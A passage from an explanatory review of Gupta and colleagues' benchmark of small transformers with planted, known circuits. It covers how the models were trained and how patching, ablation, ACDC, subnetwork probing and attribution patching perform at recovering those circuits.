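Patching only the assigned parts doesn't keep the rest of the network out of the computation. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned part does so correctly, while two other parts add x and −x. The output is right, and patching the assigned part changes it exactly as the program predicts. But patching only one of the other two parts also changes the output, although neither has an assigned step. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patched parts with no assigned step and penalised any change in the output.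 They trained their 16 main models until all passed both tests on every validation input, and later expanded the collection to 86. In the one example they plot, the weights resemble those of an ordinary trained transformer much more closely than a compiled model's weights do.

They then intervened on single heads and MLPs to see whether the effects would separate the planted parts from the others:

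- Patching separated them well, but this was almost guaranteed, because the models had been through the same intervention in training.
- Setting a part to its average is a more independent test, and only the planted parts had an effect.
- Setting a part to zero gave false alarms, because some parts outside the planted algorithm also affected the output.

The false alarms probably occur because training made the outputs of the unassigned parts constant but not zero. If such a part outputs 4 on every input, later layers may come to rely on the 4. Replacing the output with its average preserves the 4, while zeroing removes it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted algorithm may therefore not fully describe the model, but they also note that many researchers already consider zeroing unreliable. Both points can be true, because the part supplies a constant that the model needs but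 carries no information about the input.

### Recovering the whole circuit

Gupta and colleagues also tested five methods that search for all the connections in a circuit. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. One method, ACDC, repeatedly removes the connections whose patching changes the output least (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Two others are versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts of a model it can mask. The last two are attribution patching with ordinary gradients and with integrated gradients.

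ACDC did significantly better than every method except attribution patching with integrated gradients. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than one from the original version of subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between these two methods. Gupta and colleagues conclude that attribution patching with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC, but with only 16 models, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the methods are equal. In one model, every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

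Plain attribution patching may have done poorly partly because of how the models were made. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every test. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, found plain attribution patching efficient in ordinary language models. Integrated gradients seem to work well in both settings, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a version of them has the best average performance on the MIB benchmark.

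Gupta and colleagues treat their models as a minimum test, arguing that a method that fails on them will also fail on large language models. A method that succeeds on them may still fail elsewhere, because each model is tiny and runs a single algorithm. Training also discourages redundancy. If a second head restored the original answer after the assigned head was patched, the output would no longer match the program's, and training would penalize the network. So these models probably lack the backups that make single faults misleading in language models.

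ACDC could miss part of a circuit in a network with backups. Suppose the output is max(a, b) and both units have an activation of 1. If ACDC tests a first, removing it changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. Removing b then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps b and reports it as the whole circuit. This circuit would pass the usual test of ablating everything outside it, even though a does the same job in the intact network. A benchmark could expose this error by planting two copies of the same step and counting how often a method finds both.
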